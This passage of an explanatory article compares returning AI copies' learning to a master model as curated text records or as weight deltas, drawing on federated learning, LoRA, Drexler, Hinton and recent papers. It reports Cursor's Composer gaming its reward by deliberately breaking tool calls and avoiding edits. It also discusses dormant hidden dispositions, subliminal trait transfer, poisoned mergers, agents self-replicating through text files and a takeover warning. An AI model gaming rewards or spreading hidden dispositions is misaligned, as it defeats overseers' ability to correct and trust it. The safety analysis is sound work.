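# Returning what AI copies learn to a master model: curated experience data versus weight changes

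## What it means to return a copy's learning to a master model

The AI models behind chatbots and coding agents are large files of numbers. Whoever holds such a file can copy it exactly and run thousands of copies at once, each on different work. One copy might spend a month on a hospital's billing software while another searches patents. Both will learn things the original file does not contain, such as which of the hospital's tables has wrong dates or which odd search terms turn up the older patents. When the job ends, the operator can discard that knowledge and start the next job from the original, or return it to the original so that every later copy starts with it.

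The master model is the protected version from which all working copies come. An instance is one running copy that works and learns on its own, and an inheritance channel is the form in which its learning returns to the master and so reaches later copies. One channel is an experience record, which is readable material from the instance's work, such as transcripts, tool outputs, outcomes and lessons it wrote down. The master's keepers retrain the master on that material. Another channel is the set of changes that learning made to the instance's weights, the numbers inside the model. The keepers add those changes to the master directly. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed designs built on records, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that sharing weights gives digital minds an advantage over people.

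Companies normally freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is drawing on notes stored in a separate database, and telling it that it did well does not change the weights. Whatever the copy learned during its month at the hospital is therefore kept only as text, if it is kept at all.

### Copied minds before language models

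The choice between discarding and keeping what a copy learns predates current AI systems. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman considered it for emulations, hypothetical software models of human brains that an owner could copy, save and delete like any other program. The owner could get a clear picture of a saved emulation's loyalties by testing it at length in staged situations and inspecting its software directly. But copies made from it may come to want different things as they live through different experiences. Shulman's remedy is to delete each copy after it has worked for a while and replace it with a fresh copy of the same saved state. This leaves the copy's values no time to drift, but it also discards what the copy learned.

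Shulman did allow for some learning. If a job needs more background than a fresh copy has, the owner can let one copy acquire it, take a new snapshot and run the subtasks from there. The owner can also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, and build the next generation's template from the ones that did best. Building from a selected copy keeps everything in it, including anything unwanted, and loses whatever the deleted copies knew.

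The economist Robin Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that a single central mind that allows only short-lived copies would gain stability but lose innovation. He argued that copies adapt to different tasks, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their adaptations. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the copy specialized for it. He also doubted that anyone can easily separate the values in a large mind from the rest of it. When parts of a large system adapt to local circumstances, their values may change as well, and finding and removing those changes might take a lot of effort. If he is right about that, whoever maintains the master model can't simply add the copies' skills without also adding their changed values.

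Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, discussed the kind of merging that Hanson thought might be hard. They imagined minds joined through an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain. They observed that if memory is stored in the strengths of connections between neurons, then pooling memories means combining the changes in those strengths that each line of thought produced. This is very nearly the weight-change channel, described for brains. They also noted that someone could attack an enemy's merger by deliberately building a flawed mind to join it. They suggested that copying only part of a mind might transfer memories and skills without all of its desires and preferences, but left open how far the two can be separated. Neither their paper nor Shulman's contains an experiment, so together they offer a list of worries, which has held up rather well.

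The same ideas now appear in discussions of AI companies. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that people overlook the collective advantages AIs have because they are digital, including that they can be "copied, distilled, merged". He has since imagined agents that do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model. However, distilling and merging are different operations that start from different material.

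### Weights, deltas and adapters

A neural network is a web of simple units, and each connection between two units has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one affects the other. Write θ for the full list of weights. In one training step, a program runs the model on some examples, measures the error L, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. This list of slopes is the gradient, ∇L. The program then moves every weight a little way downhill:

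θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is a small step size. Training repeats this many times. If the weights were θ0 before the learning and θ' after it, the weight delta is

Δ = θ' − θ0,

one number for each weight in the model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call this difference a task vector when the learning was for a single task. Adding it to the starting model at full strength gives back the trained model.

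A full delta is as big as the model, which is a problem when there are many of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual way to shrink them, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W0 and learns a change of the form ΔW = BA. For a d×d matrix, B is d×r and A is r×d, where the rank r is small. Together they hold 2dr numbers, while a full delta would hold d². With d = 8,192 and r = 16, that is 262,144 numbers instead of about 67 million, or 0.39%. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter (A and B together) changes nothing until training begins.

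On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used r = 4 on only two kinds of matrix, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They could add BA to the frozen weights when deploying the model and subtract it later to recover the original. This makes a merge easy to undo, though presumably less so after further training has built on the merged weights. An adapter's small size also limits how much it can practically change the model. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is fine for amending a recipe, but turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes.

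### Merging, distillation and curation

Merging combines several weight deltas into one model by arithmetic, with no training on the data behind them. In its plainest form, which *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) also uses, the merged model is

θ0 + Σ λi Δi,

where Δi is the delta from instance i and λi is a number that sets how much of it to use. Shulman's promotion of a single winning copy is the special case in which one λ is 1 and all the rest are 0.

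This arithmetic partly addresses Hanson's doubt about merging. Ilharco and colleagues trained copies of an image model on eight separate tasks, such as reading traffic signs and classifying satellite pictures, and added up the deltas. Models merged from two copies kept on average 98.9% of the separate specialists' accuracy, while the best model merged from all eight kept 91.2%. So adaptations can be combined, but some accuracy is lost as more are added. These were narrow classification tasks, very different from a month of office work.

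Copies of a master model all start from the same weights, which matters if their weights are later averaged. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 examples, and then averaged the weights of each pair. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights. When they had started from the same weights, it had a lower error on the full training set than either of the original two.

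Another route is distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a "student" network on the probabilities that a large "teacher" network assigned to every possible answer. When the teacher classifies an image as a 2 but assigns a small probability to 3, the student can learn something about what 3s look like. In one test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single setting that biased the student against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

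Distillation belongs to the records channel, or at least overlaps with it. Training the master on transcripts that an instance wrote trains it to imitate that instance, even if the keepers think of the transcripts as reports about hospital billing. Text contains much less information than a full table of probabilities, so the digit result doesn't apply directly to transcripts, but it shows that a teacher's outputs can teach a student about something that appears in none of the examples.

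Developers curate the raw record before training on it by selecting, filtering and rewriting the material. The filtering also shapes what the model learns. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor had been discarding every example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a malformed request to read a file. Because discarded examples brought no penalty, Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and marking them as bad.

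### Who computes the change, and from what

Both channels produce a master with different weights. Suppose Ei is the experience of instance i. With records, the master's keepers gather E1 to En, curate them, and run the training that turns θ0 into a new master, so they compute the change themselves from material they can inspect. With deltas, each instance has already trained on its own Ei, and the keepers receive only the resulting weight change, Δi, which they scale and add. The experience itself may never leave the place where the instance worked.

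Engineers have built both arrangements, for reasons that had little to do with safety. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, often uses many workers at once. In a widely used method called A3C, the workers calculate gradients and send them to a central server. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) instead has workers send sequences of what they observed, what they did and what reward followed, and a central machine does all the learning. This was meant to increase speed, since one machine with a graphics processor handles large batches of experience efficiently, and the paper reported processing data more than 30 times as fast as A3C on a single machine. But the central model has changed by the time a worker's experience arrives, so the experience comes from a slightly outdated version, and the group had to devise a mathematical correction for the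 lag. A master that keeps learning while its copies are away would face a similar problem with either method, since weight changes also start from weights it no longer has.

McMahan and colleagues proposed a contrasting method, federated learning. A server sends the current model to a sample of phones, and each phone trains it on its owner's messages or photos. The server then averages the resulting weights using the merging formula, with each λ set to the phone's share of the examples. Konečný, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Federated Learning*, restricted the updates to a low-rank form to save bandwidth, five years before LoRA.

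The design was meant to protect privacy by keeping raw data, such as passwords, on the phone. This also makes it hard for whoever maintains the master model to find out what a copy learned from. An update can still reveal some of the data. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a very simple language model, the non-zero entries in a gradient show which words the user typed, but that such information is harder to recover from the sum of many gradients from a large network.

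The records channel also has a gap, because material that people can inspect may still go uninspected. Cursor's Composer is the clearest working example. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from its users' sessions, converts them into reward signals, recalculates the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has got significantly worse. Each cycle takes about five hours. Staff could not read that much text in that time, so Cursor relies on software, the tests and monitoring after release to do the checking.

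### A running example and four tests

Suppose a master model has 100 billion weights and its operators deploy 1,000 instances. When it finishes its work, each instance returns either a record of 1 million tokens or one weight delta. The record is about 750,000 English words, or roughly 4 megabytes of plain text, so 1,000 records total a billion tokens and 4 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, the precision implied by the GPT-3 figures above, a full delta is 200 gigabytes and 1,000 of them are 200 terabytes. If all the weights were in matrices of the size used earlier, a rank-16 adapter for the whole model would take about 0.8 gigabytes, and 1,000 adapters would take about 800 gigabytes. A full delta is therefore about 50,000 times the size of a record, though file size is a poor guide to how much an instance learned.

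Four tests distinguish curated experience data from weight changes. One is reviewability, which is how much a person, or a program working for them, can find out about a change before it reaches the master model. A reviewer with enough time can read a 750,000-word record of experience. A weight change, or delta, consists of 100 billion small numbers, and experiments are needed to determine whether anyone can read them.

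Returned learning can also carry hidden dispositions. A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way, intended or not, like Composer's habit of breaking its own tool calls. Some are dormant behaviours, which appear only under a particular condition and not in ordinary tests. The planted mind in Sotala and Valpola's merger could be one of these. Even in the records channel, reading the records may not be enough to catch hidden dispositions, because a trait can pass from one model to another through training data that does not mention it, which is called subliminal learning.

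Information carried is the share of an instance's learning that reaches the master. Transcripts may show only part of a skill the instance has learned, and a low-rank adapter or a merge with 999 other deltas can also lose information. Finally, the burden of a method includes computing, storage, reviewers' time and any ability the master loses in the process. Retraining a model of 100 billion weights on a billion tokens takes substantial computing. Adding up a thousand deltas takes only arithmetic, but each instance must first be trained separately.

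## The case for returning readable records and retraining on them

People who want learning to return as readable records mostly argue from the fact that nobody can look inside a trained model and list what it knows. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) assumed that AI systems could already build better AI systems, that their contents were opaque, and that people would use them anyway because the pressure to do so would be too strong to resist. Even then, he argued, developers could control what information went into a system and what it kept afterwards.

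### Letting only finished products accumulate

In Drexler's scheme, developers first have a capable AI produce the smallest system that can still learn well. He calls this distillation, but he means compression toward a minimum description length, not training a student model to imitate a teacher. A system that only has to be good at learning can do without vocabulary, history and plans about the outside world, which all take up space. The developers then teach it a limited, audited body of knowledge for one specialty, such as designing hypersonic aircraft. Drexler calls this step knowledge metering. After that, they start every task from the same saved checkpoint, so nothing the system learns in one task carries over to the next.

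That last step throws away what the system learned, as happens when Shulman's copies are deleted. Drexler therefore allowed a looser policy, in which learning builds up as "canonical representations" of finished work, such as theorems, digital circuits or mechanical designs. In his example of an engineering system, some components propose designs, others test them, and a curator adds those that are new and good enough to a catalogue that later jobs can search. The system gets better at engineering even if every component starts each job unchanged.

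A theorem written in standard notation can carry little information besides the theorem itself. Most of what an instance learns at work has no canonical form, whether it is a note such as "The dates in this table are wrong before March" or a month of transcripts from a billing office. Retraining a master on such material is therefore much more permissive than what Drexler proposed. Even about his own version, he warned that it can be very hard to judge what a capable system will infer from informal knowledge about the world, and that someone could combine safe specialists into a risky whole.

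*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) added an economic argument. A manufacturer of self-driving cars gathers experience from the whole fleet, trains centrally, and can test the new software before sending it to every car. With N agents, collecting a given amount of experience takes 1/N of the time, and the training cost per agent is 1/N as large. The human supervision needed per agent falls in the same way. If one of the 1,000 instances in the running example meets an unfamiliar situation and asks a person for advice, the other 999 don't need to ask. And if developers promptly fix the cause of each new error, each instance has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that encounters a given error.

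This works only to the extent that the instances do similar jobs, since an instance that searches patents gains nothing from learning about the faults in a hospital's tables. In 2019 Drexler was comparing central learning with agents that each learn alone, and his argument supports having a shared master. But merging weight deltas would also pool experience, so the case for records in particular has to rest on people being able to read them.

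### Updates that people can read

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes that case for AI agents that keep learning after release. It distinguishes two properties of an update. A bounded update can move the agent only a limited distance from the version the developer tested, and a legible update stores its results in a form people can read, such as a text file. Both properties are matters of degree, and people may learn to interpret some weight changes. But the post rates every risk it discusses as much more severe when updates are unbounded and illegible.

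An attacker could teach an agent something dangerous by feeding it the material in pieces that each look harmless. A filter on the agent's inputs may pass every piece. If the agent stores what it learns as text, a second filter can check what it kept. Operators can also watch those notes for changes in the agent's goals, and remove the notes if its behaviour drifts too far from that of the tested version.

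Retraining weakens this argument. While an instance keeps its lessons in a text file, the file contains what it learned, but once the keepers train a master on that file, it shows only what they gave the master to learn from. What the master actually learned is in its weights, which the filter can't inspect, and subliminal learning makes this difference matter in practice. The keepers still have a full list of what they trained on, which is useful when something goes wrong.

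### Repairing, tracing and reusing

Suppose the keepers discover after release that one lesson from a patent-searching instance was wrong. If they stored the old master θ0 and the records, they can delete that lesson and retrain from θ0 to get a master that never saw it. With deltas, they can set that instance's λ to zero and merge again, but this discards everything else the instance learned. The delta has no separate entry for the bad lesson, because many lessons will have changed the same weights. Retraining is more precise but probably more expensive.

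Records also help people find the cause of a fault. Jackson and colleagues describe a second bad habit in Composer, the coding model that had learned to break its own tool calls. Part of its reward came from the edits it made to users' code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it did not write. Without a fix, it would have made fewer and fewer edits. The engineers noticed the drop while monitoring the model, traced it to a quirk in the reward rule and changed it. They could do this because they had both the users' interactions and the rule that scored them. Keepers who had received only a finished weight delta would have seen the same drop but had no records for tracing its cause.

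Finally, records can outlast the model that produced them. The developer can train any later model on them, provided they are still helpful there. Old weight changes can't be applied to a base model with a different number of weights, and they may not work on a model of the same size with a different training history. Averaging McMahan's digit networks worked badly when they had started from different weights.

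### Federation over Text

Yao, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Federation over Text*, tested whether it is. Their method copies the plan of federated learning, but the agents return written advice instead of weight updates. Each round has four steps:

1. Each agent solves its own task, using the current library of advice. Agents can run different models and different methods.
2. The agent looks back over its work for techniques that might be useful elsewhere, and writes a short message on when and how to apply them. The task and the full transcript stay with the agent.
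3. A central server groups messages and older library entries that involve similar skills, looks for links between them, and rewrites them as general insights. One message can contribute to several insights, so a trick from mathematics can end up in advice that helps with chemistry.
4. The server sends the new library to every agent.

The agents get no feedback on whether their answers were right. The group ran five rounds on office tasks, such as web research and financial analysis, with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and three rounds on exam questions with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They built one library from 23 office tasks and the other from 2,500 exam questions, then tested both on new material. The scores below are percentages.

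| Test | Agents alone | All messages, unmerged | Merged library |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench (the 23 office tasks) | 84.1 | 87.0 | 94.2 |
| PinchBench, new tasks | 84.7 | 76.9 | 92.2 |
| ClawEval (new office tasks) | 56.5 | 69.6 | 74.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (the exam questions) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| AIME 2026 (new, mathematics) | 43.3 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (new, science) | 53.5 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
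| LiveCodeBench (new, programming) | 32.3 | 35.5 | 43.3 |

The merged library adds 11.9 points on average. Giving agents all the messages unmerged adds only 3.3 and lowers scores on the new PinchBench tasks. In the top row, a ten-point difference is little more than two tasks out of 23, but the gains on new material are harder to dismiss. Agents with the library also generated 5.5% fewer tokens on their tasks, not counting the tokens used for reflecting and merging. For the office tasks, the merged library was about 2,000 tokens long and the unmerged messages about 28,000, so curation helped more here than volume.

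The library also helped a different model. Gemini's library raised DeepSeek's ClawEval score from 56.5 to 69.4, while Gemini's unmerged messages lowered it to 43.9. Yao and colleagues think agents pick up the weaker model's mistakes when they read its messages directly, whereas the server weighs many messages together. DeepSeek's library also raised Gemini's score from 19.3 to 32.9.

The agents in these experiments consulted the library as they worked, and nobody changed any weights. The results are therefore good evidence that text can carry useful learning between copies, and even between models, but they don't show that a master retrained on the same text would gain as much. An attack that tried to reconstruct the agents' tasks from their messages scored below 0.25 on a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. That is reassuring for the hospital, though the group offers no formal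 guarantee. However, if the transcripts stay with the agents to protect privacy, a reviewer at the server can read an insight but can't check it against what happened.

### Retraining on what users do

Coding assistants already learn from deployment logs, because users' reactions provide a score that is easy to collect. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains it on which suggestions people accept or reject and releases new versions throughout the day. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer, another Cursor model, on live users. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The company is reporting on its own product, and the improvements in quality are modest, but the figures come from real users. The group prefers such data because a computer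 is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

Similarly, GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from April 24 it would train on inputs, outputs and code snippets from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub's chief product officer said that training on data from Microsoft employees had already led users to accept more suggestions. GitHub exempted its Business and Enterprise customers. A similar exemption would presumably cover a hospital's month of billing work, so some of the most informative records may never reach the master.

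Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that AI laboratories waste most of this material. He says that around 30–50% of their computing goes to running models for users, and that this work currently does little to improve the models. Yet a model can learn what organisations want from it, and what mistakes it tends to make there, only in deployment. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who gets ever more case studies but has never had an internship.

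Patel only partly supports the records view, because he rejects its two simplest forms. He thinks it makes no sense to train a model to predict every word of a transcript, since people don't get better at a job by memorising each day of it. He also thinks notes alone aren't enough, because if each saxophone student tried the instrument once, wrote down what went wrong and handed the notes to another beginner, nobody would learn to play.

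His preferred method is on-policy self-distillation. At the end of a long session, a copy's context, the text it can draw on, contains everything that happened. The original model attempts the same kind of work without that context. For each token, a program compares the probabilities the original assigns with those the experienced copy would assign, and training reduces the difference. The method needs no outside score and gives feedback on every token instead of once at the end.

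This still counts as a records method because the trainer needs the session record to recreate the experienced copy. But the master learns from tables of probabilities, which a reviewer can't read as they would a lesson. Patel points out that weight updates need many examples. Tab uses hundreds of millions of requests to learn only which edits people accept. A fact about one hospital's tables might appear in only one of 1,000 records, and a master trained on all of them could easily fail to learn it.

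### Unread records and bad lessons

The most obvious problem with readable records is that people will read very few of them. The 1,000 instances in the running example return a billion tokens, or about 750 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take 50,000 hours, which is a year's work for 25 people. To keep up with a five-hour cycle like Composer's, 10,000 people would have to read without a break. Reading a sample would reveal common faults but would probably miss rare ones. If one of the 1,000 records is bad and reviewers read ten at random, they have a 1% chance of picking it.

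So models will have to do most of the reviewing, and a reviewing model that is a copy of the master may share the fault it is checking for. Condensing the records first makes them short enough for a person to read. The 2,000-token library from the office tasks would take about six minutes. But a model wrote that summary, and the reader has to trust that the model left out nothing important. Human reading is probably most useful after someone suspects a problem, when a search can narrow a billion tokens to a few pages.

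The lessons may also be wrong. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, Ray and Goyal (2026) gave two small language models, each with about 7 billion weights, short written rules for playing text-based games. Rules that people wrote and matched to the right game raised the success rate from 15.6% to 20.6%. The models could evidently follow good rules, but they were poor at writing them. When a model drew rules from step-by-step records of its own play, success was 1.9 points lower than with the original instructions. An automated search that used 642 practice games gained 1.3 points, well within the margin of error. Of the 32 rules the researchers checked by hand, seven were sound, nine were too generic to be useful, and sixteen were shortcuts, mistaken or malformed.

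This seems to contradict Federation over Text, but differences between the two experiments could explain it. Yao's group used more capable models and merged lessons from many agents, while most of the game rules came from much less evidence. Neither group retrained a model. The game experiments offer slight evidence for keeping full transcripts. Rules drawn from step-by-step records beat rules drawn from summaries by 3.75 points, but the lower end of the margin of error was zero. Ray and Goyal warn that a single bad rule can spread an error across many later tasks. They advise developers to record where each rule came from, test important behaviour before release, limit what an update may change and keep a way to undo it.

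Text is also easy to steal or spread. The master in the running example is a 200-gigabyte file, which its owners can guard. An agent whose habits and goals are stored in a few text files could use copies of them to start new agents, without touching the weights. The blogger Egg Syntax calls this personality self-replication. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* agrees that this is one way learning stored as text may be more dangerous than learning stored in weights, but treats hidden spread through unreadable shared memories as the larger concern. Retraining may help a little, because the keepers can delete the instances' files once the master has absorbed the useful lessons.

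The same post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models can do what people have done since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields and then building further fields on top of them. If they can, he thinks they will have to keep updating their weights, because a model can't absorb centuries of new ideas just by reading them as text. Retraining on records does update the weights, so his objection applies mainly to agents that keep their learning as notes. But a master can learn a new idea from the record only if the instance that worked it out wrote it down, or at least showed it in its work.

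## The case for returning weight changes directly

The main reason to return a weight delta is that it contains all the changes learning made to an instance, including anything the instance never wrote down. Hinton has made the best-known argument that this is a powerful way to share knowledge, and he begins by comparing it with how people do so.

In an interview, The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton estimated that a sentence contains "maybe 100 bits" of information and that two people talking are lucky to pass on 10 bits a second. Two copies of one neural network can study different parts of the internet and average their weights as they go. If they have a trillion weights, he said, they share trillions of bits a second. He repeated the argument to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in June 2026. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes him as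 saying that such copies would exchange "of the order of a trillion bits". That equals ten billion sentences at 100 bits each, although the size of an update is a poor measure of how much the copy learned.

People can't share what they learn this way because no two brains have the same wiring. Hinton said in an interview that a full list of another person's connection strengths would be useless to him. The same would be true of computers that relied on the quirks of their own hardware. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton explains that such a machine could pass on its knowledge only by having a younger machine mimic its outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process". This method is called distillation, and Hinton helped develop it.

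Hinton's account of why weight sharing is powerful is also his reason for fearing it, and he isn't recommending that developers build systems this way. According to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he had always believed that AI would get smarter by working more like the brain, then suddenly realized that digital copies had something much better. He told The Diary Of A CEO that this realization changed his mind about whether AI might become smarter than people. The summary of his talk ends with a warning that people probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control.

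Hinton's copies keep their weights identical to one another by continually averaging them. An instance that spends a month in a hospital's billing office doesn't average its weights with the other copies during that time, and a small calculation shows why this difference matters.

### Averaging two copies, step by step

McMahan's federated learning uses a procedure called federated averaging. Suppose a master model has a single weight, w, and estimates the hours a job will take as w times the number of documents. Copy A has a job with one document and copy B has a job with two, and both jobs took four hours. The error is half the squared difference between the estimate and the true time, and the step size η is 0.1.

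1. The server sends both copies the current weight, w = 1.
2. Each copy takes a training step on its own job. A estimated one hour, which was three too few. Its gradient is −3, so it moves to w = 1.3. B estimated two hours, which was two too few. Its gradient is −2 times its two documents, or −4, so it moves to w = 1.4.
3. A returns a change of +0.3 and B returns +0.4. Neither sends any details of its job.
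4. The server weights each change by the copy's share of the examples, here one half each. The average is +0.35, so the new master has w = 1.35.
5. The server sends out 1.35 and the next round begins.

A single machine with both jobs would have averaged the gradients −3 and −4 and also moved to 1.35. So copies that take one step between averages lose nothing by keeping their data separate. Over many rounds, w settles at 2.4, the value with the lowest total error on the two jobs.

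Now suppose each copy trains alone until it fits its own job perfectly. A reaches w = 4 and B reaches w = 2, so the average is 3. The total error there is 2.5, compared with 1.6 at w = 2.4. Another round doesn't help, since A goes back to 4 and B to 2. Each copy has fitted its own experience too closely for the average to recover what a machine with both jobs would have learned.

Averaging works better in large networks than in this example. McMahan and colleagues found that letting each device train for longer before averaging cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. But they still averaged the weights many times, and the devices started each round from the same weights. A thousand instances that return their weight changes only once, after a month of learning separately, are much closer to the case where w ended at 3.

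### Phone keyboards

Google announced in 2017 that it was testing federated learning in Gboard, its phone keyboard. A phone takes part only when it is idle, charging and on a connection that doesn't use up its owner's data allowance. It sends back only a weight update.

In *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (2018), Hard, Rao and colleagues at Google trained a small network on users' phones to suggest the next word. Training took 3,000 rounds over four or five days. About 1.5 million phones contributed, roughly 500 per round, and each trained on about 400 sentences. The finished model predicted words better than the same kind of network trained on a central server. The server had only text from users who had agreed to share it, while the phones could learn from what people actually type.

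The keyboard's success is good evidence that returning weight changes can work outside a laboratory. It is also the strongest practical argument for the method, because few people would hand over their private messages as experience records, even if a company promised to curate them carefully. But the keyboard network had only 1.4 million weights, and the master in the running example has about 70,000 times as many. The keyboard also learned one narrow skill, and its weight changes were averaged every couple of minutes. Its success therefore gives little indication of what would happen to a large model whose copies had spent a month on different jobs.

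Another common reason for sending weight updates is that they can be smaller than the data, though this depends on the work. In the running example, a text agent's record takes up 4 megabytes and a rank-16 adapter takes up 800, so the record is easier to send. But a robot that films its work at 5 megabits a second, eight hours a day for 20 days, produces 360 gigabytes of video, which is 450 times the size of the same adapter.

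### Skill that resists being written down

People can often do things that they can't fully explain, and Patel's saxophone students would make little progress using one another's notes. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* applies a similar idea to language models, comparing today's models to patients who can't form new memories and depend on diaries and whiteboards. It grants that better notes, better search and longer contexts might be enough for any practical purpose, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. But it argues that learning from text in the context probably recombines ideas the model already has, while changing the weights could form new ones. Byrnes makes a similar point in the LessWrong post that argues for readable updates.

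The essay describes a hypothetical company that pays for a model trained continually on its code, documents and internal messages, until the model has absorbed the company's tacit knowledge. In a billing office, that might include a sense of which claims look wrong. An experienced clerk may have this sense without being able to list the signs, and an instance might develop it without ever writing a useful lesson about it.

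Some experimental evidence suggests that weights can retain what a model loses when it relies on its context. The essay describes work by Google researchers who replaced part of the language model Llama 3 with blocks whose weights change as the model reads, some quickly and others slowly. In one test, a model had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material. A standard model that relied on its context forgot the first language when it learned the second. A version with three levels of changing weights did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

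However, the researchers taught both languages from text. The test suggests that weights can retain lessons better than a context does, but it doesn't show that those lessons are hard to write down. Retraining a master on records also changes its weights, so tacit skill is a reason to prefer deltas only when the record doesn't reveal the skill. A transcript of the experienced instance's decisions might teach the master which claims look wrong if it contains enough decisions, but a delta doesn't depend on what the transcript contains.

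Merging weight changes into a master model avoids a practical problem with letting each instance learn in its own weights. Servers run a model cheaply by processing many users' requests together, which works because those users share the same weights. Most of this saving disappears if every instance has its own. The essay therefore predicts that developers will start with updates they can compute offline and share among many users. Weight changes merged into a master can be shared this way, because every later copy has the same weights again.

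### Weight changes in place of messages

Agents that work together usually send each other text. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Good Agentic Friends Do Not Just Give Verbal Advice* that this is wasteful, because one agent has to turn its internal state into words and the other has to process all of them before it can use them. Their system, TFLOW, sends temporary weight changes instead.

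They used three copies of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. The first copy plans how to reason about a question, the second looks for relevant knowledge, and the third answers. The first two each read the question once but write nothing. A separate network, the generator, converts the numerical activity inside each of them into a rank-4 adapter for the third copy, and the system combines the adapters as

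ΔW = 2(g1B1A1 + g2B2A2),

where g1 and g2 add up to 1 and set how much each sender contributes. This is much like merging, except that the system chooses the proportions afresh for every question. The third copy answers with ΔW added to its weights, and then the system removes it. Bao and colleagues trained only the generator and the parts that feed and combine its output, on 32,000 examples, which took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

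The paper compares TFLOW against one copy working alone and against three copies exchanging text. Accuracy figures are percentages, and token counts are averages per question.

| Test | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with TFLOW | Tokens alone | Tokens with text | Tokens with TFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 59.0 | 71.5 | 67.0 | 1,079 | 4,825 | 998 |
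| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.0 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 1,337 | 5,381 | 900 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 16.2 | 26.5 | 23.2 | 2,782 | 8,188 | 2,242 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.8 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 1,533 | 5,500 | 1,301 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 56.7 | 75.0 | 65.2 | 1,756 | 5,879 | 1,662 |

TFLOW beat the single copy on every test, by 7.0 to 8.5 points. It used 72–83% fewer tokens than the text system and ran 2.3 to 4.6 times as fast. But the text system was the most accurate on all five tests, and by almost ten points on HumanEval+. Bao and colleagues attribute that gap partly to text messages giving the agents more room to plan and correct a program. TFLOW also took 14–22% longer than the single copy on four of the tests because of a small-scale version of the serving problem, in which questions with different weight changes can't efficiently share a batch.

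Some of TFLOW's improvement probably does not come from communication. An ordinary adapter trained on the same data and used for every question also beat the single untrained copy on all five tests. On average, TFLOW scored 7.6 points higher than the untrained copy and 4.3 points higher than the adapter, so nearly half its advantage could come from extra training. Text messages raised average accuracy by 11.7 points without any training.

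Another test gives better evidence that the weight changes convey information. On the school mathematics questions, the group also gave the third copy adapters that weren't made for the question it was answering. Random adapters barely helped, those made for other kinds of task helped somewhat, and those made for other school mathematics questions helped more, but the adapter made for the question itself helped most. An adapter can evidently contain information about a particular question that no agent has put into words.

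TFLOW discards every weight change after one answer, so nothing returns to a master model. The senders also pass on only their analysis of a single question, which is far less than a month's experience. Still, TFLOW is evidence that weight changes can pass information between copies quickly, though so far less accurately than text. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that people can't easily interpret the changes, which may make it harder to debug the system, audit it for safety, or work out which sender caused a fault.

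### A delta fits only its own base

A weight change, unlike a record, may be useless on any other base model. TFLOW has a version of this problem even though it uses a trained network to translate. Bao and colleagues built that network for one receiving model whose structure they knew in advance, so a new receiving model would need a new network.

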